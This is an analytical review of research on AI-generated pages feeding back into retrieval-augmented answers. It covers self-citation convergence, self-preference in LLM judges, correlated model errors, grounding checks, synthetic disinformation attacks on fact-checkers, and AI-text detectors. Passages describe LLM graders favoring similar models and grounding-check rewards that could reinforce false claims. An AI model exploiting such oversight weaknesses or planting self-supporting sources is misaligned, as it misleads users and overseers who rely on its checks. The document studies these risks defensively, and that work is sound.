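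As a control, Druck and Smith ran the procedure without adding any articles and saw only the usual variation between answers, though they give no figures. This rules out repeated questioning alone as the cause of the convergence, but it doesn't show that the articles have to be the model's own. Ten near-identical pages by anyone would probably produce near-identical answers. To separate the effect of authorship from that of repeated content, the researchers would have to add articles written by another model or a person to answer the same question, which they leave to future work.

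Graphite's marketing business also stands to benefit from the finding that rarely mentioned names disappear from AI answers, but the raw data are public, so other researchers can check the counts.

### Why one article has so much influence

To look for a cause, Druck and Smith returned to round 2 of Replace One, where one self-authored article appears alongside the remaining original pages. On comparison questions, GPT-5.2 Chat's citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored references, 9.4% for original pages that GPTZero labeled AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written ones. (The 38.9% coincidentally matches their January estimate of the AI-generated share of ChatGPT's references.) They don't define the rate precisely, but the numbers are consistent with each source's share of an answer's citations, since the shares for one self-authored article and seven or eight originals would total about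 100%.

The self-authored articles may be cited more often because they are better sources. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored ones scored higher on most of them. The widest gap (1.23 points) was in how directly they answered the question, and the two groups tied on accuracy. To control for these differences, Druck and Smith compared only references that scored 5 for directness, organization and relevance. Among these 193 references, the citation rate was 38.2% for the self-authored ones and 13.3% for the originals.

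They also fitted a regression to all the references. If $c_i$ is the citation rate of reference $i$ and $q_{ik}$ its score on quality $k$, the fitted equation has the form

$$c_i = \beta_0 + 0.26\,\text{Self}_i - 0.01\,\text{AI}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{8} \gamma_k\, q_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

$\text{Self}_i$ is 1 for a self-authored reference and 0 otherwise, and $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 for an AI-generated original and 0 otherwise. At equal quality scores, self-authorship adds 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29). The researchers could not distinguish the effect of AI generation from zero.

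They take this as a sign that the model is biased toward its own content, but grant that some other feature of the articles could explain the gap. An obvious candidate is the article's overlap with the answer the model was already likely to give. In round 1, the model condensed all the original pages into an answer, and the article expands that answer. In round 2, it read nearly the same pages, so it was likely to reach much the same answer, and the article was the only source that contained nearly all of it. A human editor's summary of the same pages might attract just as many citations. None of the eight scores measures this overlap, and no AI-generated page from the open web had this advantage.

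### Do models prefer their own writing?

Druck and Smith connect their result to self-preference, a bias that researchers have studied mostly in models used as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. Each tended to choose its own. If two models judged only by quality and agreed on it, their rates of choosing their own summaries over each other's would add up to 100%, but the totals were higher.

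GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, the models' preference for that text rose along with their ability to recognize it. The researchers therefore suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they don't claim to have proved it.

A later paper, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the preference but attributed most of it to models' difficulty telling good answers from bad ones. For example, if GPT-4 picked its own poor summary over a better one half the time, and picked another model's poor summary over the better one just as often, its choices would not show favoritism. The researchers added this comparison to four earlier experiments and found that it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When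 they reran the news summary experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than those of other models, by 18 and 23 percentage points on the two sets of articles. Some bias remained on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, where Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 19 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

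Newer models do favor their own answers in a medical test. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed that same answer. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. Revealing the names narrowed the gap slightly, so the models were evidently responding to something in the answers themselves.

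Roytburg and colleagues hold the judge fixed and vary the answer, whereas Ansari and colleagues compare how different judges rank the same answer. In the second design, a model that writes and judges by the same standard for a good medical answer would show a bias even without recognizing its own text. Its ranking would not necessarily be wrong, and the physicians' review needed to determine whose ranking was better is incomplete. For a system that reads its own articles, it makes little practical difference whether the cause is recognition or a shared standard, because the articles get extra weight either way.

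*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models favor their own text when answering from sources, as opposed to judging. It gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages that contained the same correct answer and asked which one they had relied on. When the AI-generated passages were paraphrases of human text, neither model showed an overall preference for its own. When they were written directly from the question and its answer, GPT-3.5 relied on them in 86% of cases for one question set and 75% for the other, while Llama 2 showed no clear preference. These last tests used only about 100 passages, but they suggest that for GPT-3.5, whether a passage was written to fit the question mattered more than who or what wrote it.

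*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) comes closer to the comparison missing from the collapse simulations. In its test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 each received one Wikipedia passage and one that a model had written for the question. Only one of the two passages led to the right answer. All four models tended to favor the generated passage, even when a different model had written it, though they usually favored their own most. The researchers attribute much of this bias to the generated passage's similarity to the question, and some to the way retrieval cuts Wikipedia text into fragments.

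Druck and Smith's 26-point effect is therefore probably due partly to the article fitting the question and partly to the match between the article and the model. If so, articles by other models could also set off a collapse, perhaps more slowly.

### Three models and one shared database

An earlier simulation did mix several models' text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, gave three small models, from Meta in the US, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, a shared database of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the database, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects, and added one of them to the database. After $t$ rounds, the AI-generated share was

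$$\frac{3t}{20 + 3t}$$

which passes 50% in round 7 and reaches 90% in round 60.

The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, averaged the 40 answers from each model, and combined the distances between the three averages into one number, which fell from over 20 to about 5. In the first round, the sample answer from Meta's model was about a price of $30,000 and US interest rates, while DeepSeek's was about companies such as PayPal and Tesla. By round 60, all three models used nearly the same words to predict mainstream adoption, with institutional integration, a growing user base and regulatory decisions.

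The models drew posts at random, so neither a biased retriever nor a preference for a model's own text caused this convergence. The AI-generated posts may not be the only cause, however. Each model always read half the database, so its sample grew from 10 posts at the start to about 100 at the end, and larger random samples resemble one another more closely whoever wrote the posts. The experiment also covers only one forecasting question, which has no known right answer.

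Wang, Pang and colleagues support the result with a mathematical stand-in, in which each "model" is just a set of weights on a few fixed clusters of points. When models $i$ and $j$ update their weights $\pi$ using $k_t$ points from the shared pool, the expected difference between them shrinks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_i^{(t+1)} - \pi_j^{(t+1)}\right] \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{k_t}\right)^{k_t}\left(\pi_i^{(t)} - \pi_j^{(t)}\right)$$

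For large $k_t$, the factor is close to $1/e$ (about 0.37), so repeated updates bring the weights together wherever they started. The researchers simplify the proof by assuming that the pool contains no human data. The models still converge, so their agreement has little to do with the outside world. The proof is only an analogy for the language models in the experiment, whose weights stayed fixed.

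### When agreement stops being evidence

Suppose that, before anyone publishes an article about the small-town museum, a model gives 1943 as the opening year in six answers out of ten, 1934 in three and 1938 in one. The spread is a sign that the model is guessing. Someone then publishes one of the 1943 answers as an article, the model retrieves it, and the next ten answers all give 1943. The spread has disappeared, although nobody has checked the town's records.

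This example goes beyond what Druck and Smith tested. Their study had no factual questions, so it measures a loss of variety, not the confirmation of falsehoods. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* gives more direct evidence, and it shows that a model's own text can outweigh a correct source. On questions where GPT-4's own passage was wrong and the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-4 answered only 17.7% correctly after reading both. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and these were 763 difficult cases out of more than 12,000 questions, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a current assistant would fail.

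New human writing could also interrupt the process, but the simulations don't include any. A local historian might publish the date from the archive, or a games magazine might publish a new list of favorites. Such a page could restore the variety only if the search tool ranked it highly enough for the model to read it. In the Search design, the tool retrieved self-authored articles more often than their share of the pool would predict.

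Druck and Smith's repeats of the Twitch simulation are the clearest sign that agreement within a run means little. In nine independent runs with the same question, a different set of streamers survived each time. Someone who saw only one run could mistake ten matching answers for a settled view of who the best streamers are, when the list depended on which answers had happened to become articles. Asking a second company's model is a better test only if that model hasn't been reading the same articles. Kai Cenat's appearance in all ten answers of round 1 was evidence about the six original pages, but once the model is reading its own articles, further agreement provides no more evidence about those pages.

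## How much a supporting source proves when models share errors

Finding a page that supports a claim makes the claim more likely to be true, but how much more likely depends on how often the same search would have found support for a false claim. AI-generated pages weaken this evidence little if they rarely repeat the mistakes of the model that made the claim, but if they usually repeat them, finding support is almost worthless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the difference.

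### One supporting source

Suppose a checker retrieves one source for each claim, and let $c$ be the chance that the source is AI-generated. A human-written source supports a true claim with probability $a$ and a false claim with probability $b$. For an AI-generated source, these probabilities are $r_1$ and $r_0$. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding support for a true claim divided by the chance of finding it for a false one:

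$$\text{LR} = \frac{(1-c)\,a + c\,r_1}{(1-c)\,b + c\,r_0}$$

If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true before the search and $p'$ the probability after the checker has found support, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{LR}$$

Suppose a model's claims are true 80% of the time, so the odds that a claim is true are 4 to 1. Let $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.05$ and $r_1 = 0.9$. With only human-written sources, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.05 = 14, which raises the odds to 56 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The table applies the same formula to 1,000 claims, 800 of them true.

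| $c$ | $r_0$ | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 560 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 0.43 | 0.3 | 629 | 32 | 0.95 |
| 0.43 | 0.9 | 629 | 83 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 688 | 146 | 0.82 |

Of these illustrative inputs, only the values of $c$ come from data. The value 0.43 is Druck and Smith's June 2026 estimate for ChatGPT's references, and 0.8 is roughly the AI-generated share of the top ten results at the end of the NAVER experiment.

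In the last row, a supporting source raises the probability only from 0.80 to 0.82, but 83% of all claims pass, compared with 57% in the first row. An operator who watched only the pass rate would conclude that the model had become more accurate.

Part of the loss comes from not knowing whether a source is human-written or AI-generated. If the checker knew that a source was human-written, the probability would be 0.98 in every row. For a source known to be AI-generated, the likelihood ratio is $r_1/r_0$, so the probability is 0.92 when $r_0$ is 0.3 and stays at its starting value of 0.80 when $r_0$ is 0.9.

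The formula assumes $c$ is the same for true and false claims. Obscure subjects probably have both more AI-generated pages and more model errors, so the real figures could be worse. A $b$ of 0.05 is also optimistic, because it assumes the checker seldom mistakes an irrelevant page for support. Zheng and colleagues found that VeriFastScore passed 36% of unsupported claims. If $b$ were 0.36, a supporting source would raise the probability only to 0.89 even with no AI-generated text in the index, although a checker with that error rate would presumably pass more true claims too.

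A language model can miss wrong answers even when it checks them against human-written evidence. *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering* (2023) had a model check its own answers against passages from MS MARCO, a collection that predates chatbots. The model's verdicts were more than 80% accurate, but the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and found wrong answers that the check had missed.

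### Two articles with one origin

With $c$ at 0.43 and $r_0$ at 0.3, one supporting source has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and raises the probability to 0.95. If the checker then finds a second supporting article and treats the two as independent, it multiplies the odds by 5 again and gets a probability of 0.99. But if the second article copies the first, it would support the claim whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the correct probability is still 0.95. About one passing claim in 21 is false, while the checker's calculation implies one in 100.

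The error grows quickly with more copies. Counting five articles with one origin as five independent sources would put the probability that the claim is true above 0.9999. A checker that goes with the majority of its sources also treats copies as independent, even though it calculates no probabilities.

Many cases fall between copying and independence, as when two models have learned the same wrong date from one encyclopedia article. The more often models share errors, the less a second model's page adds to the evidence for a claim.

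### How often models make the same mistake

When the page and the claim come from different models, $r_0$ is roughly the product of two rates: how often the page's model also gets a question wrong when the claim's model does, and how often the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If these rates were 50% and 60%, $r_0$ would be 0.3, or somewhat less if the page sometimes left the fact out. Studies of correlated errors have mostly measured how often the wrong answers match.

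*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The data included 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

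Using models from different companies helps only modestly. A shared developer added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face and two on HELM. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

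Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{A_{\text{obs}} - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}}$$

$A_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $A_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

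Better models make fewer mistakes, but another model is more likely to repeat the ones they do make. Errors in the tests may explain some of this agreement. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer, which is then scored as a shared error.

A newer benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports an even higher figure. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or grounding, not consensus. Grounding avoids the problem of shared errors only if the sources don't repeat the models' answers.

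Models don't always choose the same wrong answer, even on the hardest questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between that level and 100%.

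These figures are hard to convert into a value of $r_0$ for web pages. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, but a model that doesn't know when a museum opened could give any of dozens of plausible years. Matching errors should therefore be rarer for obscure dates than on these tests, and more common where one wrong answer is especially plausible.

The search can raise $r_0$. Suppose five AI-generated pages discuss a fact and each has an independent 30% chance of repeating the claimant's error. The chance that at least one repeats it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. A checker that uses the claim as its query is likely to find that page. For a self-authored reference, $r_0$ is close to $r_1$ from the start, because the article repeats the model's answer whether it is right or wrong.

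### Fact-checkers given AI-generated evidence

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) ran a direct test before chatbots were common. They selected claims that Wikipedia refuted or did not settle from FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. For each claim, they used GROVER, an early model built to generate news stories, to write ten articles with the claim as the headline. One false claim was that the annual wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988. Wikipedia described the 1988 event as the sixth, but GROVER generated an article in which Starrcade ran monthly from 1988 to 2003.

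When the researchers added these articles to the evidence, the accuracy of three checkers fell from 73% to 29%, from 71% to 29% and from 76% to 52%. Even when they allowed only one GROVER sentence per claim, the first two checkers were only about 35% accurate. The first checker was more accurate on claims that Wikipedia refuted (40%) than on claims that it did not settle (18%). Contrary human-written evidence therefore gave some protection, but obscure claims often lack such evidence.

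Du and colleagues also added more than 74 million documents that people had published online, and the same two checkers lost only three or four percentage points. But GROVER had written its articles to match the claims, and its sentences reached the evidence stage far more often than the human-written ones (65% against 17%). The larger losses from GROVER's articles therefore don't prove that AI-generated wording is more persuasive. Because GROVER received the false claims as headlines, the test also effectively fixed $r_0$ near its maximum, so it measured how checkers react to matching errors but not how often such errors occur.

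Current models resist crude falsehoods much better than earlier ones did, but polished falsehoods can still sway them. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5, rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5, with and without deceptive evidence written by another model. The evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93%. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's ratings rose from disbelief to moderate belief, although weaker evidence from an earlier method had no such effect. Most AI-generated pages don't contain deliberate deception, so the 93% increase is closer to a worst case than to what a checker would usually face.

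Some checkers also fail at the simpler task of noticing that a source does not support a claim. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers altered the retrieved passages so that a fact the model remembered no longer appeared in any of them. If the model still gave that fact, it had answered from memory, whatever source it cited. An entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, could not distinguish claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. For one Qwen model, the classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

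The Qwen model cited 35 passages for claims it made from memory. None of the passages contained the claimed fact, yet the classifier gave these claims higher support scores on average than the claims that did come from the passages. Three other entailment models did no better. The sample is small, and a large language model may judge support more accurately than these classifiers. But when a checker makes this mistake, a citation can make a claim seem better supported even though it came only from the model's memory.

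Background information about the sources would help only if it were reliable. In a small test for *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), four researchers judged 20 claims with conflicting evidence. Accurate descriptions of the media outlets improved their verdicts, but a mix that included AI-generated descriptions tended to mislead them.

### When the model knows better

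A checker's model may also have learned the right answer in training and reject the false page. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a source and then with a passage whose answer they had often altered. The table shows what the models did when only their own answer was right, and when only the passage was right.

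| Model | Own answer right: kept it | Own answer right: followed the false passage | Passage right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Developers want models to follow their sources because doing so usually corrects the model's mistakes, as the last column shows. Claude Opus corrected itself about as often as GPT-4o but accepted half as many false passages, so a model can resist false sources without ignoring good ones.

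Models were more likely to accept an altered answer when it was close to the truth and when they were less confident in their own answer. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered passage but rejected 300 mg. An error that several models share is likely to be plausible, like the 45 mg dose.

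ClashEval also tests a favorable case, in which the false source conflicts with the model's memory. When the model and the source share an error, there is no conflict to detect. Retrieving a correct page in the same search may not fix the error either. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie et al. found that models accepted convincing evidence against their memory, but strongly favored evidence that agreed with it when they saw both kinds together.

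Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, ran a similar test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the evidence for 2,250 questions to make it misleading. Gemini itself then answered 63% of the questions correctly, while three Claude models scored between 76% and 79%. The researchers think Gemini's falsehoods may be less likely to mislead another company's models. That would be a reason to use a different model as the checker, but the Claude models may just be better at these questions. Telling Gemini to override passages that conflicted with established facts raised its score to 73.5%. In a separate worst-case test, where the passage asserted a popular misconception, accuracy without such an instruction was 15%.

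Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show that the problem persists in a more recent open model, Qwen3.5. They selected questions that the model answered correctly without help, then supplied false facts from an altered knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The model was free to use its own knowledge but answered correctly only 8.2% of the time. When it first recorded that knowledge in separate notes, it answered correctly 67% of the time.

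They also prove that no fixed rule for settling conflicts between a model's memory and its sources is best in every setting. Suppose a system scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Always following the sources scores 0.8 on average if they are right 90% of the time, but −0.2 if they are right 40% of the time. Ignoring them scores 0.4 in both cases if the model's memory is right 70% of the time. To choose between these rules, an operator needs to estimate how often the retrieved sources are right, which depends on $c$ and $r_0$. Measuring how strongly the source and the model disagree can't replace this estimate, because the disagreement can be equally strong whichever one is wrong.

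When Pham Van and Tran told their system what share of the sources were correct, it beat the best existing method by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared on questions where the model didn't know the answer. Those are also the questions where a model is most likely to share an error with the page it reads.

### New topics

AI-generated answers about a new topic can appear within minutes, while people still need time to investigate. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models this case mathematically. At the start, no information about the topic exists online. Each later answer is colored red if it is bad, and green or blue if it is good. The model tracks the copies of each color as they spread between outside experts, the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model.

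An assistant that searches the web draws on both its training and the search engine. If $N^L_k$ and $N^S_k$ are the weights of color $k$ in the language model and the search engine, the assistant's weight for that color is

$$N^A_k = N^L_k + N^S_k$$

Before any training on the topic, $N^L_k$ is zero for every color, so the assistant depends entirely on the search engine. Users post some of the assistant's answers on the web, where the search engine indexes them.

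In a hypothetical example, the first answer online is wrong, and people post nine copies of it from their assistants before an expert publishes the right answer. The search engine then holds ten wrong answers and one right one, so the next user has a 10/11 (91%) chance of getting a wrong answer. The model by Garetto and colleagues also includes a bias toward quality at each step, representing the ability of people and algorithms to recognize a better answer. A strong enough bias could still lead users to the expert's answer. But on a new topic, few people have compared the answers yet, so there is little basis for recognizing the better one.

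The researchers conclude that fast adoption of AI tools and growing reliance on them can together outpace human verification. They also analyzed computer science and mathematics questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that high-quality answers take considerable time and effort to emerge. This delay is well supported, but the modeled spread of wrong answers in the meantime depends on assumptions, such as the fraction of assistant answers that users post. In an early study they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time, which suggests that users don't filter these answers well.

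Fact-checking news is also limited by a shortage of evidence. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) tested a fact-checking system on 1,337 claims from 92 machine-generated articles. The system assessed nearly 70% of them correctly and had the most trouble with claims that few sources discussed. A check on the day a story breaks is therefore less reliable than the same check a month later, when human reporting has had time to appear.

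### When an AI-generated source is good evidence

A low $r_0$ can make an AI-generated page better evidence than a human-written one. If a model carefully summarizes reliable sources, its pages might support 90% of true claims and only 5% of false ones. Their likelihood ratio would then be 18, compared with 14 for the human sources in the first calculation. The merged articles in the NAVER experiment, which were correct more often than the original pages, may have been pages of this kind.

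*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) entered AI-written notes in Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts and rate one another's notes. Many raters across the political spectrum found the AI-written notes helpful, but a helpful note could still rely on the same mistaken source as the post it corrects.

Human sources aren't independent of one another either. Reporters rewrite the same press release, and several newspapers repeated the made-up name "Brazilian aardvark" with no language model involved. Du and colleagues mention that the Croatian Wikipedia had a nationalist bias for at least ten years. Counting its articles from that time as independent sources would be the same error as counting two AI-generated copies that way.

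These points are good reasons not to treat human authorship as proof, or AI generation as disqualifying, but they don't show that the two risks are equal. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. However, creative tasks are a poor guide to factual errors, and the leaderboard data contain no human answers for comparison. A more practical difference arises because a checker is itself a language model. A reporter's mistake may well conflict with what the checker learned in training, but an error shared among models is less likely to.

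Even an accurate summary of a source is not independent evidence. If a checker retrieves both a town archive's page and an AI-generated summary of it, the two together prove about as much as the page alone. The summary is most useful when the search would otherwise have missed the archive.

### Grounding checks as training rewards

If a developer rewards a model for claims that pass a grounding check, training would presumably reinforce both the true and the false claims that pass. This is an inference from how such training works, not a measured result. In the calculation with $c$ at 0.43 and $r_0$ at 0.9, 629 true and 83 false claims out of 1,000 pass. If training taught the model to drop every claim that fails, it would make 712 claims, of which 88% would be true, up from 80%.

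But every remaining claim now passes, including the 83 false ones. If the developer repeats the same check on the same index, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't separate the true claims from the false ones. The model has kept only the errors that other pages repeat, so even a different checker will have trouble finding them if it searches the same web.

Research on language models as graders suggests how false rewards could arise. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without a reference solution. Models whose mistakes resembled the grader's got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model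 passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Goel and colleagues also trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, using 15 language tasks. The larger models improved less on tasks where their mistakes resembled those of the model that supplied the labels (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Apparently, labels from a model that makes different mistakes can correct more of the larger model's errors. The experiment used labels rather than retrieved documents and measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a model learned to repeat a shared mistake with more confidence.

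## Filtering retrieved text with AI detectors

An operator can run a detector over the search results and remove the pages it flags before a model reads them. In a 2026 simulation, 96.7% of the top 20 results were human-written after ten rounds of re-indexing with the best detector, compared with 16.3% without a detector. But the detector raised the share of correct answers by only three percentage points.

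### A detector between search and answer

In *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, Zhaoheng Huang and colleagues ran this simulation using the loop from the 2024 study and 200 questions from each of the same four question sets, but replaced the older chat models with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini. The index starts with about 21 million passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which predates chatbots. For each question, BM25 and a re-ranker pick 100 passages, the detector removes those it classes as AI-generated, and each model answers from the five best that remain.

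Each model then adds one new passage per question to the index. In the 2024 loop, every new passage after the first round was an answer based on retrieved documents. Here the simulation picks one of four methods at random:

1. The model writes about 100 words from memory.
2. It answers the question using the retrieved passages and its own knowledge.
3. It rewrites one retrieved passage without seeing the question.
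4. It rewrites one retrieved passage to make it more relevant to the question.

One question is who Ben has a baby with in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The accepted answer is Lola Pearce, but none of the four example passages names her. The passage from memory describes the show in general, and the plain rewrite lists the actors who have played Ben. The rewrite aimed at the question contains speculation about whether Ben is the father of another character's child. A page like that looks more relevant than the original but is worse evidence.

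The first loop uses only human text. By loop 10, the index holds 27 AI-generated passages per question.

### Three ways to set up the detector

Huang and colleagues mainly used the HC3 detector, which takes the question and a passage together as input. They tested it as released and also fine-tuned a version on 30,000 human-written passages and 30,000 that Llama 3.1 had generated without source text.

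For their own version, RAD, they changed only the AI-generated half of the training data. They had Llama 3.1 write passages by all four methods and added them to the index. They then searched the mixed index and had the model write new passages from the results, so the training examples included text based on earlier AI-generated text. They trained RAD on 7,500 of these second-round passages for each method.

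| Set-up | Human share of top 20 | Right answer in top five | Exact match | Answers that GPT-5-mini accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 1, human text only, no detector | 100% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 44.5% |
| Loop 10, no detector | 16.3% | 63.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Loop 10, off the shelf | 56.4% | 63.1% | 59.5% | 40.7% |
| Loop 10, fine-tuned | 73.7% | 64.8% | 61.1% | 41.9% |
| Loop 10, RAD | 96.7% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 43.8% |

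The off-the-shelf detector more than tripled the share of human-written passages, yet the models did slightly worse than with no detector, probably because it also deleted some human-written passages. In loop 1, where every passage was human-written, it deleted about 7% of them, which alone lowered exact match from 64.4% to 62.4%. The fine-tuned version wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of human-written passages.

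The fine-tuned detector instead struggled with kinds of passages missing from its training data. In loop 10, it still caught 99.9% of passages written from memory, the only kind it was trained on, but only 86.0% of answers based on retrieved passages and about 90% of rewrites. RAD caught between 96.6% and 98.9% of each kind. To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues measured how predictable the passages were to another language model. Early AI-generated passages were clearly more predictable than human ones, but the gap narrowed as models wrote from a mixture of human and AI-generated text.

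### Why the answers improved so little

Filtering could improve exact match only slightly. Without a detector, the models' exact match fell by only four percentage points after ten loops, and RAD recovered three of those points. Even a perfect filter could only restore the human-only index, where exact match was 64.4%. The models can answer from memory, and many of the AI-generated passages contain the right answer anyway.

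RAD brought retrieval almost exactly back to its starting point. Compared with no detector, it put the right answer in the top five for 14 more of the 800 questions, nine of them from Natural Questions. Exact match rose by three points, or 72 more correct answers out of 2,400. These are small differences from a single simulation, though the gain appears on all four question sets.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how the AI-generated text was written. Huang and colleagues ran the loop without a detector, using one writing method at a time. Exact match fell by 9.4% of its starting value when models wrote every passage from memory, by 8.3% when every passage was an answer based on retrieved text, and by only 3.6% when models rewrote existing passages. A paraphrase of a Wikipedia passage usually keeps its facts, so removing it to make room for the original doesn't help much.

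The change in sources may matter more for a grounding check than these scores indicate, because RAD probably kept many of the documents that could contradict a wrong answer. The study didn't include a grounding check, though, so we don't know how many false claims the filter would have stopped.

### Was RAD tested on familiar text?

RAD's training data largely matched its test data. Its training passages came from the same four methods and the same Wikipedia index as the test passages, and its training questions came from the training sets of three of the four question sets. The result shows that a detector can keep working over ten loops when its developers know in advance how people will produce AI-generated text, which an operator of a web search engine doesn't know.

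RAD was trained on the writing of only one model, Llama, but it also detected passages by Qwen and GPT-4o-mini. It also worked on PopQA, which was new to the detector because it has no training set. The same training method improved two other detectors, which kept the share of human-written text in the top 20 above 92%.

The test may have been easy in other ways. All the original human text was Wikipedia prose, so the detector never had to classify a forum post, a press release or a local history page. The human training passages averaged 145 tokens and the AI-generated ones about 122, and a classifier could use that difference. Two of the four *EastEnders* examples begin with "Background Document", copied from the prompt. The researchers removed phrases that gave away a model's authorship, but if they left that heading in, the detector could have learned to use it to identify AI-generated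 text.

A version of the detector trained on third-round re-generated passages caught slightly more AI-generated text but recognized only 93.8% of human passages, down from 99.7%. As AI-generated training examples become more like human text, a detector that learns to catch them also flags more human writing.

### The two filters in the 2024 study

Chen and colleagues had already tried a ready-made detector from the HC3 project in the original loop. The detector checked documents in ranked order until it had classed five as human-written, and the models read only those five. On Natural Questions, more than 30% of the top five results were still human-written after ten rounds, and the split between well-supported and unsupported questions developed more slowly.

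Filtering made the models' answers worse on all four question sets, and exact match on TriviaQA fell by more than 14%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector was removing useful human-written documents, which is consistent with the false positives in the later study.

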